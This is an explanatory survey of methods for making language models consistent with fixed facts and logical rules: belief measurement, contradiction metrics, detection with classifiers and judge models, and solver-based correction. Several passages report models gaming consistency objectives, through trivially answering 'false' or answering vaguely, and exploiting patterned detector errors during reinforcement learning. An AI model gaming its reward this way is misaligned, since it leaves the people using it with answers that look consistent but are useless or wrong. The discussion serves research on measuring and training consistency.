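# Training Language Models to Agree with Fixed Facts and Rules, and Whether It Reduces Contradictions

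## What it means for a model to contradict itself or a rule

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set those probabilities by training the program on large amounts of text, and then usually on questions with approved answers. This process does not store a list of facts that a developer could check for contradictions. People still use these models as sources of fact and expect their answers to be consistent, but often they aren't. A model may answer "yes" to both a question and its exact opposite, or accept that something is a flower but deny that it is mortal.

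One remedy for contradictions is to train the model until its answers agree with a *fact base* (a list of statements with their truth values) and a *rule set* (logical rules linking statements, or written rules of conduct), both written before training. Whether this works depends partly on what counts as a contradiction. A *contradiction* is a set of answers that cannot all be true together, or cannot all be right under the rule set.

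### From a yes/no answer to a belief

Contradictions are hard to count in free-flowing text, so much of the experimental work uses yes/no questions. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" They treat the probability that the next token is affirmative ("yes", "true", "Y" and "T" all count) as the model's belief that the statement is true. If the most likely next token is neither affirmative nor negative, they record the belief as undetermined.

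Suppose a model is asked "Is a daffodil a flower?" and gives probability 0.60 to "Yes", 0.12 to "yes" and 0.08 to "No", with the other 0.20 spread over unrelated tokens. The affirmative tokens add up to 0.72. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) then rescales the probabilities so that "yes" and "no" sum to one, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9.

"Belief" is only a name for this measurement. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) store a belief as a sentence, a true/false label and a strength between 0 and 1, and claim only that a system with such beliefs appears to believe something. Asking the model to write down a probability is a different measurement, and it can give a different result. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum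 to one, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average when they were read from the first token and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single written probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many responses, but only for the best models; for weak ones it is a much poorer summary. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that adding information to the prompt can make a model's probabilities less consistent with one another. A claim that training removed contradictions therefore applies, strictly, only to the way the model was asked.

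### Three logical rules and how answers break them

The running example here comes from Calanzone and colleagues. It has two statements, "a daffodil is a flower" and "a daffodil is mortal", and a rule that the first implies the second. Suppose the model assigns the first statement a 0.9 probability of being true and the second 0.4 (these numbers are invented).

An *implication* has the form "if A then B", where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. Two statements can be labelled true or false in four ways, and the implication rules out only the one where A is true and B is false. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model above gives this forbidden pair, answering "yes" to flower and "no" to mortal. Its probabilities are inconsistent even without a cut-off, because if being a flower guarantees being mortal, mortal must be at least as probable as flower, and here it is 0.5 lower. If the two answers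 are independent, the forbidden pair has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which leaves 0.46 for the three permitted pairs. (Semantic loss, a training penalty, is the negative logarithm of that 0.46.) In a real case, Calanzone and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, labelled "an albatross is a virus" true, although being an animal rules that out.

*Negation* is a simpler rule, which requires a statement and its denial to get opposite labels. Llama-2-70B broke it by answering "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". Li and colleagues found that a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when its answers were read from the first token.

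*Reverse implication* is the rule that if B is false, then A is false. It is logically equivalent to the previous rule, but a model's answers may satisfy one wording and break the other. Answering "true" to "a daffodil is not mortal" and "false" to "a daffodil is not a flower" would break the reversed rule. The example that Calanzone and colleagues print does not break it. Llama-2-70B labeled "an albatross is not a living thing" false and "an albatross is not an organism" true. The reversed rule applies only when the first statement is true, so this pair satisfies it. The second answer instead contradicts the model's other answer, that an albatross *is* an organism, which makes the example a second failure of negation.

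### Accuracy, agreement with a fact base, and self-consistency

Three properties are easy to run together here. *Factual accuracy* is how often a model's answers match the truth values in the fact base. *Agreement with a fact base* concerns consequences: take every rule whose antecedent the fact base lists as true, and count how often the model answers "true" to the consequent. *Self-consistency* is how far the answers fit one another under the rules, true or not. For implications the count is the same as for agreement, except that it starts from the antecedents that the model itself labelled true. (The word also names a decoding method, described in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which samples several lines of reasoning and returns the commonest answer. That is a different thing.)

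Add a second rule to the example, that if a daffodil is a bird then it has feathers, and compare four imaginary models.

| | Flower | Mortal | Bird | Feathers | Factual accuracy | Agreement with fact base | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact base | true | true | false | false | | | |
| Model A | true | false | false | false | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Model B | false | true | true | false | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
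| Model C | false | false | true | true | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Model D | false | false | false | false | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | no rule applies |

Model A is mostly accurate, but its one error breaks the flower rule. Model B satisfies that rule, because it denies the premise and gets the conclusion right, but it contradicts itself about birds. Model C is wrong about everything and never contradicts itself. Accuracy, rule-following and self-consistency can differ only when a model makes an error, because this fact base obeys its own rules and a model that got all 4 facts right would have all three properties.

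Real models resemble both A and C. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the comparison with A, concluding that high accuracy does not imply stable answers across equivalent wordings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) supports the comparison with C by isolating errors that persist when a question is repeated. It draws 15 random samples for a question and calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same as that answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares models' self-consistency with their exposure to clinician-validated medical mistakes, and finds that some models are high on both.

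Model D shows *trivial consistency*, which is agreement reached by uninformative behaviour, such as answering "false" to everything or refusing every request. Kassner and colleagues measure inconsistency as the number of violated rules divided by the number of rules whose condition the model believes. If every condition requires a "true" answer, a model that never gives one violates no rules. Something close to this happened when Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on single facts of which about 90% were false. The model drifted towards answering "false" to any statement. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives no credit for calling everything false, fell from 0.81 before this training to 0.03, while its implication score fell only modestly, from 0.83 to 0.72.

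Adding the negation rule closes part of the loophole, because answering "false" to both a statement and its denial breaks the rule, but it doesn't catch a model that refuses to answer. A milder problem is that some rules are easy to satisfy by luck. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that coin-flipping satisfies an implication three times out of four and negation half the time, so they subtract the chance rate from the score and divide by one minus that rate. The daffodil beliefs score (0.46 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −1.16, much worse than coin flips, although the uncorrected 0.46 might make the model look nearly half right.

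### Why training on single answers can leave contradictions in place

Fine-tuning on questions with approved answers maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $D$ is the training set, $x$ a question, $y$ its approved answer and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. Each term contains one question. Reinforcement learning replaces the approved answer with a reward for whatever answer the model produces, but it still scores one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace a wide range of failures to this, contradictions among them.

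In the daffodil example, suppose a developer trains the model on "Is a daffodil a flower?" until its belief rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The training loss falls, but if the belief about mortality stays at 0.4, the probability of the forbidden pair rises from 0.54 to about 0.59. Teaching the model a true fact has made the contradiction more likely. In practice, both answers come from the same parameters, so the second belief may well move in the right direction too, but the objective doesn't require it to.

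Next-token training on ordinary text has the same gap. Richardson and colleagues give the sentence "When driving, it is not safe to drink", which "alcohol" completes sensibly. Learning this does not directly lower the probability of "alcohol" when the "not" is missing. They tested one-token completions on twelve pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and no instruction training. On negation, the models beat chance on only 16 to 23% of examples, and larger models were not reliably better. On implications, Google's Gemma-3 family fell from about 80% at its smallest size to 45% at 12 billion parameters, because the larger models put relatively more probability on the specific fact ("a golden retriever is a dog") than on its broader consequence ("a golden retriever is a mammal"). Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that the larger models reason worse.

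Pres and colleagues concede that training on single answers could still produce consistency at scale if the data were regular enough, the model expressive enough and the coverage broad enough. They doubt that coverage will be broad enough, because developers have already used most of the readily available text and the failures persist. Their argument seems plausible, but they did not test it with an experiment. Richardson and colleagues show that next-token training is equivalent to enforcing a logical formula that exactly one assignment of truth values satisfies. They suspect that replacing this formula with looser rules might weaken the training signal. The case for adding rules to ordinary training is therefore stronger than the case for replacing ordinary training with them.

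### Scoring several answers at once

The general proposal of Pres and colleagues is to score answers in groups. Take related questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and sample an answer $y_i$ to each. A consistency function $\phi$ takes all the questions and answers together and returns a higher number the better they fit. The aim is to make its average large:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})}\left[\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\right]$$

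For the daffodil, let $\phi$ be −1 when the model answers that it is a flower but not mortal, and 0 otherwise. The average of $\phi$ is −0.54 if the answers are independent and 0 if the model never breaks the rule. Pres and colleagues combine this score with an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ in three ways.

The strictest way to enforce a rule is a hard constraint, which means maximising $\mathcal{L}$ using only models that satisfy the rule exactly. Gradient-based training generally can't do this, so in practice developers apply the constraint when the model answers, by discarding any set of answers that breaks the rule and sampling again.

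A penalty is more flexible. The developer maximises $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency matters relative to $\mathcal{L}$. Reinforcement learning can optimise this with $\phi$ as the reward. The $\mathcal{L}$ term is needed because a model that denies daffodils are flowers can score just as well on the penalty as one that affirms it. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training can settle on such useless answers, and recommend against using it alone.

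Projection starts from all the distributions over answers that satisfy the rule and picks the one nearest to the current model. "Nearest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training then moves the model towards it. (The published formula adds the divergence to a quantity that the developer maximises. To pull the model in the intended direction it should be subtracted.) For the daffodil, the nearest consistent distribution deletes the forbidden pair and scales up the rest:

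- flower and mortal: 0.36 becomes 0.78
- mortal but not a flower: 0.04 becomes 0.09
- neither: 0.06 becomes 0.13

The usual shortcut is to sample many answers, keep those that pass the check, and fine-tune on them. Of the answers kept, 78% say that a daffodil is a flower and 87% say that it is mortal. A model that learned exactly these frequencies, but still answered each question independently, would give the forbidden pair of answers (that a daffodil is a flower and that it is not mortal) about 10% of the time instead of 54%.

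### Agreement with outside rules, and agreement with oneself

Despite this apparently large improvement, the model's true belief that a daffodil is a flower has dropped from 0.9 to 0.78. The rule alone doesn't determine which of two clashing answers is wrong. If a fact base lists "a daffodil is a flower" as true, the only pair of answers that fits both the fact and the rule is "yes" and "yes", so both beliefs move towards 1.

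The function $\phi$ covers both cases, which simplifies the mathematics but is a little misleading about the evidence. *Consistency training* rewards agreement between a model's answers to related questions, with or without an external rule set. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies the version without one, where training shrinks the distance between a model's outputs under different wordings or samplings, without labelled targets. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every rewording already scores perfectly on that objective. When the targets come from the model itself, training can preserve a fault as easily as remove one, and results from such experiments provide little evidence about training on outside facts.

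Calanzone and colleagues train on labelled facts and given rules, so their results hold for cases where someone has supplied a correct list. They state this assumption and warn that fine-tuning on incorrect or inconsistent rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent.

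## How contradictions are detected in current models

Developers have to find contradictions before they can train a model to avoid them. With yes/no questions, this mostly means counting conflicting answers. Finding contradictions in free text requires a second model, which makes mistakes of its own.

### One question in five versions

The simplest check is to ask a question, ask it again in an equivalent form, and see whether the answers agree. Gu and Chen, in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, did this with 350 families of questions, each made of a base question and four rewrites. One of their families, paraphrased, runs:

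| Version | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Whenever it rains, the ground gets wet. Today it is raining. Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | Whenever the ground stays dry, there is no rain. Today it is raining. Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | (Same facts as the base.) Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | (Same facts as the base.) Is the ground not wet? | No |
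| Passive voice | (Same facts as the base.) Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The contrapositive of "if A then B" is "if not B then not A", which the previous section called reverse implication. Double negation adds two denials that cancel out, while the negation flip adds only one and so reverses the right answer. Passive voice changes the grammar but not the logic. It serves as a control, because a model that gives wrong answers after any change of wording should do so here too. Some families replace one of these with a different rewrite, such as exchanging "all" and "some" by using a negation.

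A family passes only if all five answers are right. This mixes accuracy with self-consistency, since a model that got the base question wrong and gave matching wrong answers to the rewrites would be consistent but still fail. The strict scoring also penalizes trivial consistency. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to everything would never contradict itself, but it would fail every family that has a definite answer. Because a wrong base answer always fails the family, base accuracy minus family consistency is exactly the share of families in which the model got the base question right and then contradicted that answer in a rewrite. The last column below shows this difference.

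| Model (April 2026) | Base accuracy (%) | Family consistency (%) | Right base, wrong rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning on | 96.0 | 85.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 92.9 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 7.5 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 1.7 |

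All-or-nothing scoring lowers any model's result a little. If GPT-5.4-mini had answered every version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would have passed about 95% of the families. It passed 60.3%, so the rewrites themselves must be causing most of the failures. Moving negations caused more errors than changing the wording. The model got both the base question and the passive version right in 98.7% of families, compared with 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive. The best result came from o4-mini, a small OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning.

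GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting that makes them reason before they answer. Setting it to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points. Telling the model in the prompt to think step by step added 1.4 points, which Gu and Chen did not find statistically significant.

The larger model's total stayed at 86.6% with reasoning only because two large changes cancelled out. Its score rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". On the latter, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of 250 questions without reasoning and to 119 with it, and the answer key marked all 119 wrong. If this category is left out, reasoning raises family consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%. Gu and Chen attribute the drop to excessive caution. That may be right, but the cautious answer is defensible if some of the questions rely on inferring "some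 A are B" from "all A are B", which modern logic doesn't allow unless something is an A. They print no example from this category that would show whether any of the questions rely on this inference.

The scores are imperfect measures of logic for other reasons too. In ordinary English, "No" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean "No, it isn't wet". One of the rewrites labeled "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is a fair question but not a contrapositive. Gu and Chen checked the families by hand but did not measure agreement between annotators. They also report no human scores, and people might not reach 100% either.

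### Reading the probabilities

A test that compares only a model's answers treats a "yes" with 51% probability the same as a "yes" with 99%. Richardson and colleagues instead check whether the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words obey logical rules. They turn facts from two databases, WordNet and YAGO, into unfinished sentences such as "A golden retriever is a". They treat each possible completion, such as "dog" or "mammal", as a statement that is true if the word is an acceptable continuation.

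The raw probability of a word is a poor guide to this. Dozens of words may fit, and they have to share the probability between them. So they multiply the odds of each word by an estimate of how many plausible continuations there are:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{H}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the raw probability, $p'$ the corrected one, and $H$ the entropy (a measure of spread) of the likeliest tokens, taken until they cover a set share of the total, such as 95%. In their example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The estimated numbers of alternatives are 53 and 61. The formula then gives about 0.23 and 0.002. (The paper prints 0.58 and 0.001, which do not follow from its own figures, though the contrast points the same way.)

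The rest of the method is the same as in the daffodil example, including the correction for chance. A score of 1 means the model always satisfies the rule, 0 means it does no better than coin flips, and a negative score means it does worse. The table gives the percentage of examples on which a model scored above 0, for the smallest and largest models tested in two families, Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

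| Rule | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication (a dog, so a mammal) | 79.7 | 45.2 | 82.8 | 64.1 |
| Transitivity (two facts imply a third) | 81.0 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 56.4 |
| Negation | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 20.9 |
| Exclusive categories (mammal or reptile) | 48.7 | 54.7 | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| Exclusive places (in France or in Germany) | 18.5 | 23.8 | 9.1 | 12.6 |

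The larger models do somewhat better on the last three rules and much worse on the first two. One of the printed examples shows how a larger model can do worse. The sentence begins "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of" (the cat flea), and the rule is that a flea is an insect. The 270-million-parameter Gemma gives "flea" a corrected probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78. The forbidden combination, flea but not insect, has probability 0.07 × 0.22 ≈ 0.02, and the score is 0.94. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma gives "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. Its forbidden combination has probability 0.83 × 0.97 ≈ 0.81, and the score is −2.2.

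The bigger model gives a more useful answer but scores worse. It assigns little probability to "insect", probably because "flea" completes the sentence better, and it might well answer yes if asked directly whether a cat flea is an insect. The small model scores well largely because it fails to identify the flea, and the rule applies only to a model that affirms the antecedent.

Richardson and colleagues also ran a version that gives no credit for this, in which the model has to support all the true statements in an example. On implications, Gemma-3 then scores 39.5% at its smallest size and 40.7% at its largest, and Qwen3 scores 51.6% and 53.3%, so their scores no longer fall with size. The score for Meta's Llama-3 family still falls, from 60.8% to 43.9%. Ignorance in the small models therefore seems to explain much of the pattern, but not all of it.

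Some of the other figures depend heavily on the correction for plausible continuations. With two alternative corrections, the largest Gemma-3 scores 44.4% and 59.4% on exclusive places instead of 23.8%. The poor results on negation and the decline on implications appear under all three corrections. None of these models had chat training, so the test provides little evidence about how often a deployed assistant contradicts itself.

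### The implication score and its blind spot

Small models that pass by not recognising a flea are exploiting a weakness that also affects the usual self-consistency score for implications:

$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\frac{\text{rules where the model affirms A and denies B}}{\text{rules where the model affirms A}}$$

The fraction comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). Kassner and colleagues applied it to facts about animals and plants, and used a solver (a program that searches for the truth values that best fit the rules) to reduce the violations. Li, Gupta and colleagues also report a cruder measure, which divides the violations by all the examples. They point out that this measure can fall because the model makes fewer predictions that satisfy a rule's antecedent (its "if" part), and that the conditional fraction is then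 more informative.

It is more informative, but it can still be gamed. Suppose there are 100 rules like "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", all with true antecedents, and four imaginary models:

| | Antecedents affirmed | Of those, consequent denied | Violations per 100 rules | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 90 | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| Model F | 10 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Model G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
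| Model H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

The cruder measure makes Model F look nine times better than Model E, and the conditional score corrects this. But Model G's perfect conditional score is based on only one rule. Model H denies every antecedent, as Model D did in the previous section, so there is nothing to count and its score is undefined. Evaluation code that treats "no violations" as perfect would put Model H at the top of the table.

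Reporting accuracy on the antecedents alongside the self-consistency score exposes the problem. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does this for several trained versions of one model. Two of them have similar self-consistency scores, 0.93 and 0.98, but their F1 scores on the antecedents are 0.45 and 0.79. Reporting the number of rules that applied would also help and take no extra work.

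### Contradictions in free text

These methods only work if someone has written the statements down in advance. To check an essay or a long answer, a developer first has to find the contradictory statements. The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a fairly small model trained to label pairs of sentences. Given "A daffodil is a flower", it should label "A daffodil is a plant" as entailed, "A daffodil is an animal" as contradicted, and "Daffodils are popular in Wales" as neutral.

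A text of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs, so most systems discard pairs that look unrelated before they classify anything. This loses real contradictions. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, looked for privacy policies that promise one thing and describe another, with a panel of three language models giving the final verdict. The panel confirmed a contradiction in 13.0% of the policies collected in 2026 when a similarity filter chose the pairs, and in 20.3% without that threshold. (No human experts checked the panel's verdicts, so some of the extra cases may be false alarms.)

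The classifiers can themselves be inconsistent. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. But Li, Gupta and colleagues found that when a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled a pair of sentences contradictory, it gave the reversed pair a different label about 60% of the time.

A harder problem is telling whether two sentences are about the same thing, since they contradict each other only if they are. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, trace this problem to the training data. In one widely used dataset, all five annotators agreed that a race car starting up before a crowd contradicts a man driving down a lonely road, which is true only if both sentences describe the same scene. Classifiers trained on such labels learn to assume a shared scene. The study collected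 1,143 pairs in which a claim was matched with a sentence from the wrong Wikipedia page, and only 66 were real contradictions. A classifier trained on five standard datasets found 92% of these 66, but only 16% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were real ones. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large Google model prompted with eight examples, found 59%, with a precision of 37%. These figures are worse than ordinary use would produce, because the study drew its pairs from those that another classifier had already labelled as entailed or contradicted.

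Gemini served there as a judge model, a general language model prompted to decide whether two texts agree. A judge can read context and give reasons, but its accuracy has to be measured each time, and its verdicts on single rules may not be consistent with its verdict on a whole rule set. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) sensibly chooses its judge using a dataset with 100 human labels per pair. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), a manual check of one dialogue found that Claude Sonnet 4 was right about discrepancies between two accounts 72.5% of the time and o3-mini 87.6% of the time, though the two models mostly judged different material.

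The most useful comparison is by Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*. They generated 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company, planted contradictions in them, and had people label the pairs that any of their detectors flagged, together with the planted ones. The result was 100 pairs from within single documents, of which 38 were real contradictions. (The counts below follow from the published percentages.)

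| Detector | Contradictions found, of 38 | Harmless pairs flagged, of 62 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 31 | 52 | 37% | 82% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 29 | 10 | 74% | 76% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 34 | 4 | 89% | 89% |

Across two documents, the judge found more of the contradictions (45 of 51) but also wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless pairs (96 of 255), so its precision fell to 32%. The higher detection rate is consistent with *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), which found contradictions between two documents easier to detect than those inside one.

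A current judge would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But planted contradictions may be easier to detect than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) planted contradictions in scientific papers to test automated reviewers, and every system did worse on authors' genuine mistakes than on the planted ones.

### How detector errors become wrong rewards

None of these studies trained a model on its detector's outputs, but the *LegalWiz* counts allow a rough estimate of the effect of doing so. The estimate assumes that the error rates would be the same on a model's own answers, which they may not be.

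Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the detector finds no contradiction and 0 when it finds one. With a perfect detector, consistent answers would always receive 1 and contradictory answers 0. With the GPT-4o judge, consistent answers receive 0.84 on average (52 of 62 pass) and contradictory answers 0.24 (9 of 38 pass). This difference of 0.60 still favors consistency, so training could work, but it would be slower and noisier than with a perfect detector. With the NLI classifier, the averages are 0.16 for consistent answers and 0.18 for contradictory ones, so the reward slightly favors contradiction on these pairs.

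The same holds for the shortcut of fine-tuning only on the answers that pass. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain a contradiction, the judge would pass about 779 answers, and 3% of those would be contradictory. The combined detector would reduce that share to about 1%. The classifier would discard more than four fifths of the data and leave a set that is 11% contradictory, slightly above the original 10%.

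Averages like these understate the problem when the errors follow a pattern, because a model will learn to exploit the pattern during training. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes such a pattern in NLI classifiers that check answers against a source text. The classifiers wrongly flag correct answers of a word or two, such as "two" or a queen's name, and pass fluent fabrications, such as a false founding place for a company. Using such a classifier as the reward would encourage a model to pad its correct answers without discouraging plausible false ones.

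A model can also earn the full reward for avoiding contradictions by answering vaguely, because a sentence that commits to nothing is neutral towards everything. Penalising neutral labels as well would punish many sound answers. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used a judge with the three NLI labels to compare facts stated by 20 recent models with reference material. Contradiction rates ran from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. A manual analysis attributed the contradictions to real errors by the models, and the neutral labels mainly to limits of the benchmark, such as retrieved passages that didn't include the relevant text.

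## Correcting answers with a solver instead of training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, do this with ConCoRD, a program that collects a model's answers to a batch of related questions, estimates which answers conflict, and changes whichever ones carry the lowest penalty for changing. Calanzone and colleagues later used ConCoRD as the baseline for their trained models.

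### The facts and rules in BeliefBank

Both teams ran their tests on BeliefBank, a dataset that Kassner and colleagues built around 85 animals and plants. Its facts are short sentences with a label, such as "a poodle is a dog" (true). Its rules are templates that apply to any of the 85:

- 1,836 implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", which Kassner and colleagues selected by hand from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations.
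- 388 exclusions, such as "nothing is both a dog and a bird". These rest on the approximation that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy never overlap.
- Weaker rules that run backwards, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or ...". These discourage trivial consistency.

People labelled only the facts that no other fact implies, and the rules supplied the remaining labels, for a total of 12,525. This saves work and guarantees that the fact base agrees with its own rules, but it also mislabels any exception to a rule. (Mitchell and colleagues count 12,636 facts and 4,060 rules in the same dataset. The second figure is what the rules come to if each implication counts in both directions and each exclusion once.)

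### From answers to costs

ConCoRD uses an NLI classifier in place of the handwritten rules. It first runs the model on each question and records the probability of the answer. A small second model rewrites the questions as statements, such as "A daffodil is mortal". The classifier then estimates the relation between each pair of statements, and ConCoRD discards estimates below a confidence threshold.

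The next step puts a price on everything. If the model gave its original answer probability $p$, changing that answer costs $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. If the classifier gave a relation probability $q$, breaking that relation costs $-\ln(1-q)$. The total to minimise is

$$\sum_{\text{changed answers}}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;+\;\sum_{\text{broken relations}}-\ln(1-q_j)$$

This is a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. A MaxSAT solver takes a list of logical conditions, each with a penalty for breaking it, and returns the assignment of true and false values with the lowest total penalty.

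In the daffodil example, the model answers "yes" to "flower" with probability 0.9 and "no" to "mortal" with probability 0.6. Changing the "flower" answer to "no" therefore carries a penalty of ln 9 = 2.20, and changing the "mortal" answer to "yes" carries a penalty of ln 1.5 = 0.41. If the classifier is 95% confident that "flower" implies "mortal", breaking that relation carries a penalty of ln 20 = 3.00.

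| Flower | Mortal | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| yes | yes | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| no | no | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| no | yes | 2.60 | 0 | 2.60 |

The solver changes the second answer to "yes". The resulting pair is also the most probable of the three permitted pairs, since adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. BeliefBank's solver used the model's raw confidences as penalties. With those, the penalty for denying "flower" would be only 1.5 times the penalty for accepting "mortal". With log-odds it is more than 5 times as large, so log-odds protect confident answers much better.

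A solver that uses penalties can leave a contradiction in place. If the classifier's confidence were below one third, the penalty for breaking the relation would be less than 0.41, and keeping both original answers would give the lowest total penalty.

Mitchell and colleagues tune the balance between the two kinds of penalty on a separate set of facts. For Macaw-Large, the model from the first section, they multiply answer penalties by 0.753 and relation penalties by 0.247, and discard relations below 0.855 confidence. With these settings, a single relation at 99% confidence can overturn an answer only if the model gave that answer a probability below about 82%. Changing a more confident answer takes several relations that favor the change.

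### How much it helps

Mitchell and colleagues compared the raw answers with ConCoRD's, and with a version that uses BeliefBank's handwritten rules in place of the classifier's estimates.

| | Raw model | ConCoRD | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, F1 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| Macaw-Large, self-consistency | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-3B, F1 | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Macaw-3B, self-consistency | 0.871 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

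Surprisingly, the estimated relations produce more accurate answers than the rules people wrote. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than strictly following a fixed list. The classifier can also find conflicts that the list leaves out, which might explain part of the difference in accuracy.

These averages don't show that ConCoRD also made many correct answers wrong. Of the 1,000 answers it changed on Macaw-3B, it corrected 723 and made 277 wrong.

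Kassner and colleagues report a larger gain from their own solver and the handwritten rules, which together raised Macaw-Large's F1 from 69.3% to 85.8% and its self-consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%. But their F1 before correction is about 14 points lower than Mitchell and colleagues report for the same model on nearly the same facts, perhaps because the prompts differ. The two gains are therefore not comparable.

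### When the confident answer is the wrong one

Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "a daffodil is a bird" and 0.4 to "a daffodil has feathers", so the probabilities and penalties are the same as before. The solver keeps the false answer about birds, because changing it would carry a penalty of 2.20, and changes the correct answer about feathers, for a penalty of 0.41. This removes the model's one contradiction but raises its errors from one to two. A self-consistency score would count this as an improvement.

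A false belief usually conflicts with many true ones, which helps the solver reject the false one. In BeliefBank, the raw model's answers included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with several other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate".

Several weak rules can also combine to overturn a correct answer. The raw model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". Rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules weakly connect such properties with cats. Together, these rules outweighed a much stronger rule that excluded the answer. The weak rules were presumably the backward ones. If so, the rules that prevent a trivial solution also caused this error.

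Mitchell and colleagues also worried that a true statement may imply dozens of others, and if the model gets a few of those wrong, the easiest way to remove the contradictions may be to reject the true statement. ConCoRD therefore has an optional correction that scores an implication higher when both of its statements are true than when its antecedent is false. This correction raises Macaw-3B's F1 from 0.886 to 0.931.

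### REFLEX builds its own rules

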